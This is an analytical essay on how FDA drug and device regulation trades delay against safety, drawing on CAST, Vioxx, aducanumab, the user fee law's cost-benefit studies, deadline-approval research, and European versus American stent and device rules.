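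Removing drugs already on sale took far longer than keeping them out would have. Companies lose money when approval is delayed, but they profit from delays in removal because the FDA lets a product stay on the market while its case is open. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a May 2026 final decision on one hormone combination and several cases that are still unresolved.

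### Why large trials matter

Hooper and Henderson would keep a check on safety and drop the proof of effectiveness, because they think doctors and patients can find out for themselves what works. The heart-rhythm drugs of the 1980s are the best evidence against this. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Flecainide and encainide suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that they would save lives. The FDA had approved both by the end of 1986 because they controlled irregular rhythms, and doctors prescribed them widely. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that the episode was a case of massive sponsorship bias, in which the drug industry's financial interests played a large part.

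The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing the inference in June 1987. Doctors at 27 centres first gave the drugs openly to heart attack survivors to find those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, according to the registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Only those patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals after an average of ten months, and the causes of death come from the trial's own analysis.

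| | Flecainide or encainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from all other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. They had suppressed these patients' extra heartbeats, so the indirect measure improved while the death rate more than doubled. The trial continued with only a third drug, moricizine, until the investigators stopped that too in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of the 665 patients taking moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 not taking it.

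No practising doctor could have noticed this. A doctor treating 20 such patients would have expected about one death in ten months without the drugs and about two with them, and those deaths would have been from the condition the drugs were meant to treat.

CAST supports the use of large trials that count deaths, but it is a weak example of the FDA's approval process working, because the agency had already approved both drugs and the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the trial. The process worked better with torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that substantially raised "good" cholesterol. Pfizer abandoned it in 2006, before it went on sale, because in a trial of about 15,000 people, more of those taking it were dying than those who weren't.

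Doctors can also apply the result of a failed trial too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they wrongly extended the CAST result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. If flecainide would have helped some of those people, the reaction to a wrong approval has kept a useful drug from them, much as a wrong refusal would have.

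### Vioxx and aducanumab

Merck's painkiller Vioxx was the best-known false approval of the following decade. It was meant to relieve arthritis without the stomach bleeding that older drugs caused. When the FDA approved it in May 1999, the agency had data on roughly 5,000 patients, most of whom had taken it for months rather than years. There was already some reason to worry about the heart, because research had shown that drugs of this type reduced a substance that helps prevent clots. An FDA reviewer noted that the trials were too small to settle whether Vioxx increased the risk.

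A trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients, published in 2000, should have changed the assessment of Vioxx. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, an older painkiller, but four or five times as many heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. The FDA negotiated with Merck over the label and did not get a warning about heart risks added until 2002. In September 2004, a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps showed about twice as many heart attacks and strokes with the drug as with a placebo, and Merck withdrew it. By some estimates, Vioxx caused tens of thousands of deaths.

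It is debatable whether approving Vioxx in 1999 was a mistake on the evidence available then. The clearer failure came afterwards, when a strong warning did not lead to a trial that would have settled whether the drug was dangerous. The FDA could not order such a trial until Congress gave it the power in 2007. Hooper and Henderson cite Vioxx to show that lawsuits give companies a strong incentive to avoid dangerous drugs, since the litigation nearly ruined Merck. But the threat of lawsuits did not stop Merck from selling Vioxx for four years after the first large trial had given warning of the danger.

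Aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, was approved through a route called accelerated approval. This lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, provided the company then confirms that benefit. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. In the complete data, the higher dose appeared to slow patients' decline slightly in one trial but not in the other. Almost all of the FDA's outside advisers were unconvinced. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, because the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Many patients in the trials had developed swelling or small bleeds in the brain. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely refused to pay for the drug outside trials, and Biogen dropped it in 2024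 without finishing the confirmatory study.

Nobody will know whether aducanumab was a false approval, because the company abandoned the study that could have shown whether the drug worked. Lecanemab, a related drug that also clears amyloid, later slowed decline modestly in a large trial, so the indirect measure may have had some value. Medicare's refusal to pay for aducanumab probably protected more patients than the FDA's decision did.

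### The cost of waiting

Like the patients in CAST, most of the people whom critics count as victims of the FDA's most famous delay had survived heart attacks. Henninger writes in *Drug Lag* that beta-blockers, the family of heart drugs that includes propranolol, were available in Europe in 1967 but not in the United States until 1976, and that they would have saved at least 10,000 lives a year. The figure goes back to Wardell, and *Deadly Overcaution*, a 1990 article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes his exchange with the FDA's commissioner, Donald Kennedy. Kennedy defended the delay, saying that some beta-blockers were suspected of causing tumours and that the agency had wanted long-term animal studies before millions of people took them for years. Wardell replied that one beta-blocker, practolol, could be saving 10,000 Americans a year.

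American doctors could already prescribe propranolol, so the dispute was about other beta-blockers and about official approval for more uses. Practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. Wardell knew this and thought that doctors could by then keep the harm trivial compared with the benefit. The best proof that beta-blockers save lives after a heart attack came only in 1981, from large trials of timolol and propranolol, and the FDA approved timolol for that purpose the same year.

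Marotta On Money's *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a critique of the agency, dates the first clinical evidence to 1974. If Wardell's figure is right and doctors would have acted on that evidence at once, the seven-year wait led to up to 70,000 deaths. The true number must be lower, because doctors take up new treatments slowly and those who were convinced could already have prescribed propranolol. It was still probably in the thousands.

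Flecainide also had a plausible theory behind it when doctors began giving it to the same kind of patient, and it killed many of them. Beta-blockers had somewhat better evidence, since some early trials had counted deaths. But a regulator in 1975 who approved every heart drug that looked promising would have saved many lives with beta-blockers and lost many with flecainide.

Streptokinase, which dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks, is a cleaner example. The Competitive Enterprise Institute article multiplies the 700,000 Americans who reached a hospital with a heart attack each year by the 9% who died there and by the 18% by which the drug reduced deaths, which gives about 11,000 lives a year. The FDA took two years to approve the application, so the article's total is 22,000. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every patient would have received the drug immediately, but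 the reduction in deaths was at least measured directly. The article's other example, the ulcer drug misoprostol, is much weaker because it assumes that preventing ulcers prevents deaths in the same proportion and that everyone at risk would have taken the drug.

AIDS made the harm of waiting for drugs visible for the first time. In October 1988 a large crowd of activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters against the pace of approvals. The agency had already approved AZT, the first drug against the virus, in 107 days, after a trial in which 19 patients died on placebo and only one on the drug. It then let more patients take experimental drugs outside trials. One treatment that activists wanted, inhaled pentamidine, prevented the pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS. Another, dextran sulfate, which patients smuggled in from Japan, barely entered the bloodstream when swallowed.

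### Whose deaths get noticed

In 1974, Commissioner Schmidt explained the pressure on his staff. He could not find one occasion in the FDA's history when a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, but hearings criticising approvals had been so frequent that "we aren't able to count them". A reviewer who approved a drug that turned out to be dangerous might have to defend the decision in public, and could avoid that risk by asking for another year of data.

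Critics call the people who died waiting for a drug the "invisible graveyard". They argue that even honest, competent regulators will demand too much evidence if they are held responsible only for deaths whose victims can be identified.

Carpenter agrees that officials care about blame but disputes that it always pushes them towards refusal. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*, he explains that the FDA's main penalty for missing a review deadline is damage to its reputation, because investors, financial analysts and patient groups complain. He and his colleagues found that approvals bunched in the two months before the deadlines that Congress set from 1992, which they had not done in earlier decades. Patients with a well-organised lobby can also make their losses visible, as the AIDS activists did. The Competitive Enterprise Institute article treats AIDS as an exception, but Alzheimer's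 groups also campaigned hard for the approval of aducanumab, which suggests that it was not the only one. Schmidt's account is convincing for the 1970s, but Carpenter's fits the period since 1992 better. Blame probably still pushes officials towards refusal when a disease is rare or its patients are poorly organised.

The argument about invisible victims omits that many victims of bad drugs are invisible too. The birth defects thalidomide caused were so unusual that three affected babies in one Sydney hospital were enough to make McBride suspicious. Heart attacks are common, so the extra ones a drug causes don't stand out, and the patients who died on flecainide looked like ordinary heart patients. People tend to notice rare and strange harms, whether or not they are the largest.

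Well-documented cases show that a single approval can injure thousands of people and that a single delay can probably lead to thousands of deaths. They cannot show how often such errors happen, because people remember and retell cases for being extreme. In 1985 Dale Gieringer, a critic of the FDA, tried to estimate the totals. Using drug disasters in countries with looser rules, he estimated that the FDA's extra caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties a decade, and that its delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths. The high end of the delay estimate is nearly six times the low end, and his method could only count disasters that somebody had noticed.

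The Marotta On Money critique cites a 1995 comparison in which companies or regulators withdrew about 3% of approved drugs for safety reasons in the United States, 3% in Spain and 4% in Britain. On that measure, American caution added little safety. But withdrawal counts miss harms like those found in CAST until someone runs a large trial, and drugs that are merely ineffective are rarely withdrawn for safety reasons.

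## Speeding up the FDA: lives gained and lives lost

Gieringer had to guess how many people a faster FDA would have saved or harmed. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made it possible to test this. Companies began paying the FDA to review their applications, and in return the agency committed to deadlines. The law sped up decisions without changing the proof a drug needed, so economists could compare slower and faster reviews by the same agency under much the same standard.

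### Fees in return for deadlines

In the first year a company paid $100,000 to file an application that included clinical data, plus annual charges for its factories and products. By 2004 the filing fee had reached $573,500. Small firms and makers of drugs for rare diseases could get exemptions. The fees eventually covered about half of the FDA's spending on drug reviews, and much of the money went to staff.

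The agency promised to finish 90% of its reviews on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which offered something new for patients with few options, and 12 months, later shortened to ten, for the rest. To meet it, the FDA had to "review and act on" an application, which meant approving it, listing what the company still needed to fix, or explaining why the drug fell short. The FDA could therefore meet its deadline for a drug and still not approve it for years. Congress renewed the law in 1997 and has done so every five years since.

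Approval times fell sharply, as the FDA's own data show.

| Period | Average months from application to approval | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–86 | 33.6 | 27.1 |
| 1987–92 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| 1993–97 (first fee law) | 18.6 | 16.2 |
| 1998–2002 (second fee law) | 16.1 | 12.3 |

Review times were already falling before the 1992 law, so the law cannot explain the whole drop. AIDS activists were pressing for faster decisions at the same time, and from 1997 the FDA could accept a single trial in some cases. Faster reviews under the law need not be less careful, because an agency with more reviewers can finish sooner and still read everything.

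### Turning months into life-years

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) is the best-known attempt to weigh the lives saved by faster drug approval against the lives lost. Tomas Philipson had advised the FDA's commissioner, and of his three co-authors, one worked for a drug company and another for an investment firm.

They first estimated how long each drug would have waited for approval without the law. They fitted an equation to 662 new drugs submitted between late 1979 and 2002, controlling for factors such as disease area, priority status and trial length. Approval times had been falling by about 1.7% a year, then fell by 9% to 10% a year under the first fee law and by about 5% a year under the second. Finally, the researchers removed the law's effect from the equation to predict each drug's wait had the law not passed.

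They then estimated how much the faster approvals were worth to drug companies. They had sales figures for 284 drugs from 1998 to 2002, which they extended over 15 years using the typical rise and fall of a drug's sales. In their calculation, a later approval delays all of those sales, which makes them worth less today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the sales were worth $1,149 billion with the law and $1,134 billion without it. After production costs, which they set at 20% of sales, and $0.9 billion in fees, companies gained about $11 billion from the law.

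That gain is only 1.2% of the companies' total profits before research costs. If a delay costs companies only interest, at 3% a year, a gain of that size corresponds to a speedup of about five months, so the estimate covers only a small change in timing.

Patients gain too, if a drug is worth more to them than its price. Sales figures do not show the size of this gain, so Philipson and colleagues estimated it under two extreme assumptions. The first is that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and each unit costs the same to produce. The most profitable price for a company with a patent then leaves buyers a surplus half as large as the profit, and buyers gain much more once the patent expires and the price collapses. Under this assumption, patients gain $19 billion from the law. The second is that the company charges every buyer the most that buyer would pay, so patients gain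 nothing until the patent ends, and their gain is $7 billion. Including the companies' share, the total gain is $31 billion under the first assumption and $18 billion under the second.

To compare this with deaths, they divided by $100,000, a common estimate of what a year of life is worth, which gave the headline figure of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years gained. The figure is a sum of money converted into years of life, not a count of patients who lived longer because a drug arrived sooner.

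To estimate the losses, they looked at the nine drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. The FDA had received voluntary reports of 3,252 deaths from doctors, patients and companies who suspected that these drugs had caused harm. They added up the years that each person could have expected to live, given their age and sex, and got about 55,600 life-years. They called this an extreme upper bound because they had assumed that the FDA would never have approved any of the nine drugs without the law and that none of the drugs had helped anyone.

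They also checked whether the law had let through more bad drugs. Companies withdrew between 2% and 3% of new drugs both before and after 1992, and the difference in timing could easily have been due to chance. But withdrawals are rare, as they admitted, so the test would probably have missed a real increase.

On these figures the law gained three to six times as many life-years as it lost. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), the journal version, lowered the bottom of the range, putting the gain at $14 billion to $31 billion, or 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, and kept the loss at about 56,000. The margin depends heavily on the dollar value placed on a life-year. The 2005 paper also used $300,000, which cuts the gain to between 60,000 and 103,000 life-years, so at the low end the gain barely exceeds the loss.

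The method has other weaknesses, and they don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. It treats every drug still on the market as worth at least what buyers paid for it. The FDA's review of older drugs had found hundreds that doctors kept prescribing without good evidence that they worked, and this method would count their sales as a benefit. Insurance makes the problem worse, because an insured patient may take a drug that is worth less to them than its price. The method also leaves out deaths from drugs that stayed on sale, such as flecainide, which killed many heart attack survivors.

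On the other side, the calculation ignores patients abroad, who may have got some drugs sooner because Americans did. It also assumes that a drug approved five months late would stay useful for five months longer. If a better drug replaces it on the same date either way, patients lose five months of treatment, which is worth more than the interest.

### Recounting the Vioxx deaths

Vioxx accounted for 1,349 of the 3,252 reported deaths. That number is almost certainly far too low, because a report reaches the FDA only if somebody suspects the drug, and few doctors would suspect a drug when an elderly patient has a heart attack. The FDA warns against using the reports to calculate how often a drug causes harm, and reviews of such systems have found that about 94% of adverse reactions to some kinds of drugs go unreported.

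In 2005, FDA epidemiologist David Graham and his colleagues estimated the deaths differently. They used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group in California, to compare heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx and those taking similar painkillers. Applying the extra risk to the number of American prescriptions, they estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious cases of heart disease. If 44% were fatal, Vioxx caused 38,720 to 61,600 deaths, at least 29 times as many as in the reports.

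A 2024 recalculation used Graham's figures in the 2008 analysis and changed nothing else. Philipson and colleagues had assumed that each Vioxx death meant 16.2 lost years of life, so the new estimate of the loss from this one drug is 627,000 to 998,000 life-years. That loss is worth $32 billion to $232 billion, depending on the discount rate and the dollar value assigned to a life-year. Subtracting the largest estimate of the fee law's gain, $31 billion, leaves a net loss of $1 billion to $201 billion.

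The lower end of that range does not quite hold up. It uses a 9% discount rate for the deaths and a 3% rate for the gain. At 9% the gain in the 2005 version is $30 billion. The deaths should also be discounted from 2001, the average year of the reported cases, back to 1992, as they were in the original. The sum is then

38,720 deaths × 16.2 years × $100,000 = $62.7 billion, and $62.7 billion ÷ 1.09⁹ ≈ $29 billion.

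The law therefore has a net gain of about $1 billion instead of a net loss of $1 billion. The reported deaths from the other eight withdrawn drugs, valued at about $1.8 billion, cancel that out, so this case is a tie. The case is also unusually favourable to the law, because it combines the smallest number of deaths with the largest gain and a discount rate so high that a life lost in 2001 counts for less than half as much as one lost in 1992.

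At the more usual 3%, with a life-year worth $100,000, the result depends on the death count as follows. The second row scales up the reported deaths, assuming that 94% of deaths went unreported.

| Deaths caused by Vioxx | Life-years lost | Value of the loss, $ billion | Gain of $18–31 billion minus the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,349 (voluntary reports) | 22,000 | 2 | +16 to +29 |
| 22,500 (reports, scaled up) | 364,000 | 28 | −10 to +3 |
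| 38,720 (Graham, low) | 627,000 | 48 | −30 to −17 |
| 61,600 (Graham, high) | 998,000 | 76 | −58 to −45 |

Somewhere between 14,500 and 25,000 deaths, the harm from Vioxx alone cancels the estimated benefit of getting 284 drugs to patients sooner.

Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths as the product of a mathematical model built on assumptions. Any estimate of the deaths a drug causes through a common disease has to be, because nobody can examine a particular heart attack and tell whether the drug caused it. Counting deaths from the voluntary reports requires a much less plausible assumption, that doctors spotted and reported nearly every case. A better criticism is that people who had heart attacks while taking painkillers for arthritis were probably less healthy than average, so they may have lost fewer than 16 years each. Halving the years lost would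 bring Graham's lower figure to $24 billion, in the middle of the range for the gain.

The more serious objection is that the FDA might have approved Vioxx even without the fee law. The law did not decide what evidence Merck had to supply, and a slower reviewer would have read the same trials. If the law only brought the drug to market five months earlier, the average for the whole group, it would be responsible for five of the 64 months Vioxx was on sale, and so for about 8% of the deaths, or 3,000 to 4,800 people. At $100,000 a life-year, that loss is less than half of even the smaller estimate of the gain.

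A long enough review might have made a bigger difference, though. Merck applied in November 1998 and got approval six months later. If the review had lasted 28 months, the average for 1987 to 1992, the FDA would have decided in the spring of 2001, after the arthritis trial that gave the first strong warning about heart attacks. Without the law, the review would probably have taken less than 28 months, since reviews were already speeding up and priority drugs like Vioxx took more than a third less time. It is unclear whether the trial results would have come out before the decision. Even if they had, the FDA might have approved the drug with a warning, and many doctors would have gone on prescribing it.

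So it is too strong to conclude that the fee law did more harm than good. But the recalculation does show that Philipson and colleagues' upper bound was not an upper bound, and that the harm from a single widely used drug can outweigh the benefits of years of faster approvals. Counting withdrawn drugs hides this, since Vioxx and a drug that hardly anyone took each count as one withdrawal. Benefits are probably just as uneven. One drug, such as the first effective treatment for tuberculosis, can be worth more than hundreds of others, and sales figures will understate its value if patients would have paid far more than the price.

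### Approvals just before the deadline

Researchers can also look for harm from haste by comparing drugs within the fee period. A regulator that misses a deadline can lose funding and is visibly late, while the damage from a careless approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. Carpenter and his colleagues argued that this imbalance would push the FDA to decide some applications before it was ready.

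A 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with other drugs. Of those approved just before a deadline, 14% later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the strongest the agency can put on a label. Among the other drugs, the share was 3%.

The FDA objected at once. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* quotes Janet Woodcock, then the agency's head of drug evaluation, who called the deadlines "guidelines" and denied that staff would approve a drug before they were ready. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency could not reproduce the numbers, and that another official said the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If that is right, drugs approved near a deadline are typical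 of new drugs.

Carpenter admitted that he had missed four or five black box warnings and replied that the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved just before the deadline, 15% had a severe problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. Only a little over a quarter of the approvals in his data came just before the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark unless the two sides were counting differently.

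Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. The gap between the percentages is unlikely to be due to chance. But if just four of the 13 had avoided trouble, the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual test, and both sides had found several errors in the data.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis over a longer period with more measures of problems, including safety alerts, and found the same pattern. They also looked at the FDA's meetings with outside advisers and suggested that deadlines may mostly cut short the last stage of a review, when the agency and the company settle the label and decide how to warn doctors about risks. This would explain why the problems often show up as warnings added later. They added that deadlines might still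 do more good than harm overall if the drugs arrive enough sooner.

The economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported that after they cleaned the data and allowed for other differences between the drugs, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Clark Nardinelli worked for the FDA and had led its response in 2008.

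The other differences matter because the applications that take until the last week are not a random sample. A drug with an awkward safety signal is likely to use up all the available time, and it would probably have had more problems later whatever the deadline. This presumably explains some of the link between last-minute approvals and later problems. But in a survey from the early 2000s, 18% of FDA medical officers said they had felt pushed to approve a drug despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. The survey doesn't show that those drugs were bad, or how many reviewers felt the same before 1992.

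Studies of overall review speed are as divided as studies of deadlines. Mary Olson, an economist at Tulane University, reported in 2008 that drugs with shorter reviews had more serious adverse reactions after approval, including ones that led to hospital stays and deaths. Once she accounted for review length, whether the fee law was in force made no difference, so any effect the law had on safety came through speed. In the same year, Grabowski and Richard Wang found no link between faster reviews and serious reactions. Both studies relied on voluntary reports, which are better for comparing drugs than for counting deaths. Such reports would miss many of the heart attacks that Vioxx caused, so neither study can rule out a few large hidden harms.

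### Learning from other countries' patients

The drug lag had one advantage for Americans, who could learn about a drug's rare side effects from patients abroad, as they did with thalidomide. Faster reviews shrink that advantage, and so does the shift toward launching drugs first in the United States. Between 1982 and 1992, companies launched 44 new drugs first in the United States and 260 first in the European Union. Between 1993 and 2003, they launched 156 first in the United States and 151 first in the European Union.

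Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, tested how speeding up the FDA affected drug safety. She counted the adverse reactions reported in the first two years on the American market for each drug the FDA approved from 1990 to 2004. Unlike earlier work, she separated whether a drug had been launched abroad first from how long it had been used there.

The longer a drug had been in use abroad before its American launch, the fewer serious reactions Americans reported. This is consistent with foreign experience teaching doctors whom not to treat, or leading companies to drop the worst drugs before applying. Trials cannot easily replace that experience because they rarely include children, the very old or people taking several other medicines.

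But drugs launched first in the United States also had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad, even though they had no foreign record. Olson called this surprising. One explanation is that companies send their strongest applications to the FDA first. Another is that they launch their least innovative drugs, such as slight variations on existing ones, in the United States first, but she found about the same effect among novel drugs as among the rest.

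If the first explanation is right, American launches have a good record because the drugs themselves are good, and launching a given drug in America sooner would not make it safer. Ending the lag then makes the drug somewhat riskier for Americans, because they lose the evidence from earlier use abroad. But they get the drug sooner, and patients in other countries now benefit from American experience. Whoever takes a drug first bears the risk of discovering its harms, so the total harm falls only if someone collects the evidence sooner or uses it better.

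Philipson and colleagues weighed the value of getting drugs five months earlier against the deaths from drugs that were later withdrawn. If another five months of review would also have led to better warnings on drugs that stayed on the market, their calculation leaves out many small harms, which nobody has added up.

### The FDA's changes in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA went further on speed by announcing a new voucher for companies whose products serve what it considers national priorities, such as moving production to the United States. A voucher holder can expect a decision within one or two months of a complete application, instead of the usual ten to twelve. The first approval, in December 2025, was for an American-made version of an old antibiotic, so it did not test whether such a quick review would catch an unknown risk.

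By Philipson and colleagues' method, cutting eight months from a review brings a modest gain, about 2% of a drug's total value at a discount rate of 3% a year. The gain could be far larger for a drug that saves many lives, but faster review can save only so much time. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) puts human trials and review together at 6.6 to 13 years, most of it spent on the trials.

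Changing the amount of evidence required could therefore save more time than speeding up the review. Two such changes are the FDA's recent switch to one trial as the default and its plan to ask for less manufacturing data before the first human trial. Asking for less manufacturing data loses little information about whether a drug works, but dropping a trial can lose a good deal, including information about safety. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000 and each trial gives the drug to 1,000 people, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 86% with two trials and 63% with one. Even two trials would rarely produce enough cases to prove that the drug was responsible.

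The new default's effect will depend on how many companies were still running two trials, and Kaplan's figures suggest fewer than the old rule implied. Nobody can yet measure the effect on patients. Vioxx was on sale for more than five years before a trial settled whether it was safe, and the drugs approved under the new policies have been in use for only months. The fee law expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it, and Congress will probably have to decide before there is enough evidence to judge the new policies.

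## Changing the standard of proof: medical devices and Covid vaccines

The fee law sped up the FDA's reviews but barely changed how much proof the agency required. Medical devices provide better evidence on the effects of changing that standard, because Europe and the United States have required different amounts of testing for the same devices, and the FDA has moved some types of device from stricter rules to looser ones.

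### Stents in Europe and the United States

A coronary stent is a small metal mesh tube that a doctor inserts into a narrowed heart artery. Newer stents also release a drug that limits scar tissue. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) uses monthly prices and purchases at 372 American and 416 European hospitals to compare the two stent markets from 2004 to 2013.

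The FDA requires the maker of a high-risk device to show that the device is safe and effective. For a stent, this usually means randomised trials that cost tens of millions of dollars. Under the European rules of the time, the maker chose one of more than 70 private certifiers, called notified bodies, and had to show only safety and basic performance.

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stents on the market | 11 | 39 |
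| Products with a published trial before launch | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median total trial time | 28 months | 19 months |

Stents sold in both Europe and the United States reached Europe ten months earlier on average, and drug-releasing ones 17 months earlier. Four-fifths of the European products never reached the United States. These made up 23% of the stents that European doctors used, so there was substantial demand for them. The gap in choice was narrower within a single hospital, which used about eight products in Europe and five in the United States.

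Grennan and Town looked only at Europe to find out whether the extra American testing was worth the wait. Some stents on sale there were also in trials for the FDA, and European heart specialists followed the results at conferences and in journals. If doctors learned from the trials, use of those stents should have become steadier and risen on average as doubts faded. Grennan and Town measured how widely use varied across stents of the same age, after allowing for each product's average level. Over the first two years on sale, this spread fell by more than half for stents in American trials and by about 15% for the others. Trial results could also reduce a stent's use, as when CoStar, a promising new stent, lost much of its European market after a full trial showed that it worked less well than its rivals.

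The difference between the two groups is suggestive, but its standard error is large enough that chance could explain it. The paper supports the finding with a comparison to balloon catheters, which faced similar rules in both regions and showed no sign of the same learning.

They then built a model of how doctors learn. A doctor starts with an estimate Q of a stent's quality and some uncertainty about it, measured by the variance s². New results give a reading A, which has a variance of its own, v². The doctor combines them by Bayes' rule:

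new estimate = [s² / (s² + v²)] × A + [v² / (s² + v²)] × Q

new variance = s² × v² / (s² + v²)

If s² is 4 and v² is 12, for example, the doctor gives the new reading a weight of one quarter, and the variance falls to 3. Doctors who dislike risk prefer a stent they know well to an equally good one they are unsure about, so they value a lower variance. Grennan and Town estimated how much they value it from how purchases responded to prices and trials. They weighed this benefit against the months that patients wait for a better stent, the cost of the trials, and the loss of products whose makers would not pay for trials.

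In the model, total benefit to buyers and makers is highest when trials last at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required. American policy is statistically indistinguishable from this optimum, and Europe could gain 3% to 7% by requiring more testing. Europe was already benefiting from what American trials showed, whereas in the thalidomide years Americans had learned from foreign patients. Europe would have lost 6.4% if the United States had adopted European rules.

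Doctors learned almost nothing about the stents by using them. Nobody in Europe systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened next. If monitoring after sale could teach as much as trials at no extra cost, the gain would be 15% to 18%, because stents could go on sale sooner and doctors would still learn how well they worked. This is an extreme case, since doctors do not choose stents at random, but the gain is several times that from any change to testing before sale.

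The study does not measure the value of a basic safety check, because both regions checked that stents were safe. It also omits stents that nobody invented because trials were too expensive, which biases the result in favour of strict rules.

Europe has since tightened its rules, and manufacturers complain that the resulting delays discourage new devices. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, says that until recently the evidence for this came mostly from the manufacturers' own reports. It describes a new economic model in which a longer assessment uses up part of a device's patent life. The model predicts that restoring three years of protection for high-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%, which suggests that the omission matters.

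### Moving devices to a looser class

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied changes in American rules for medical devices. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices generally need approval based on clinical evidence, which cost firms an average of $75 million in one industry survey. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which cost an average of $24 million. Most Class I devices need only a registered factory.

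The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device down a class as evidence builds up. Rogers examined 12 types, including soft contact lenses, that the agency moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and a much larger group, including ventilator tubing, that went from Class II to Class I. For each type he measured the change after the move and subtracted the change over the same years in similar devices. He preferred to compare each type with the two never-reclassified types that had the most similar records over the previous five years. He also made comparisons with devices for similar ailments and devices that the FDA reclassified later. Before the moves, innovation had followed similar paths in the reclassified and comparison groups.

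After a device type moved from Class III to Class II, companies submitted about four new devices of that type a year instead of one, and filed about 140% more patents. Other inventors cited those patents more often, and investors valued them more highly. The rate at which new companies entered each type rose by 600%, from roughly one every 14 years to one every two. Prices of the procedures that used these devices did not change noticeably.

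The move from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on innovation. Patents rose by an estimated 62%, though this could be chance when measured against the preferred comparison group. Prices of related procedures fell by about 27% (Rogers gives 32%, which is the change in logarithms), but this covers only the 15 device types that a language model could link to particular procedures. When human coders made the links, the fall was about 13%.

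The effects on safety are less clear. Rogers states in his abstract that severe adverse events do not increase. But for devices moved from Class III to Class II, his preferred comparison shows a statistically significant increase of about three reported hospitalisations a year for each type, from a baseline of one every four years. Reported deaths also rose, though the evidence for this is weaker. These are counts rather than rates, so some of the increase may come from more people using the devices. Rogers could link only three of the 12 types to numbers of procedures, too few to correct for this. The other comparison groups give noisier results, so we can conclude only that the looser rules may have caused some harm.

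Rogers reports a large fall in serious events for devices moved to Class I, with 1.77 fewer hospitalisations a year per device type in the preferred comparison. The average before the change was only 0.14, so hospitalisations cannot have fallen by 1.77. The estimate must mean that reports rose much less for these devices than for the comparison group.

Fiedler gives a reason for caution in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a critique of an earlier version. The FDA's adverse event database began taking reports from hospitals in 1991, distributors and volunteers in 1993, and manufacturers in 1996, and many of the moves to Class I happened around the same time. Because there were few reports of any kind before the change, similar counts in that period are weak evidence of how the groups would have compared afterwards. Rogers replies that the FDA strictly enforces reporting of serious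 events, and that a later round of deregulation in 2015 produced no such fall. He also got similar results after adjusting for the number of procedures, but while this corrects for use, it doesn't account for changes in who reports.

### When courts replace the regulator

Rogers attributes the apparent safety gain to legal liability. A company that has met the FDA's requirements can often use this as a defence when injured patients sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval of a Class III device blocks many claims under state law, and in the 1990s many courts protected makers of Class II devices too. Makers of Class I devices lack this protection, so a company whose device moves to Class I can sell it more freely but is more exposed to lawsuits if it hurts someone.

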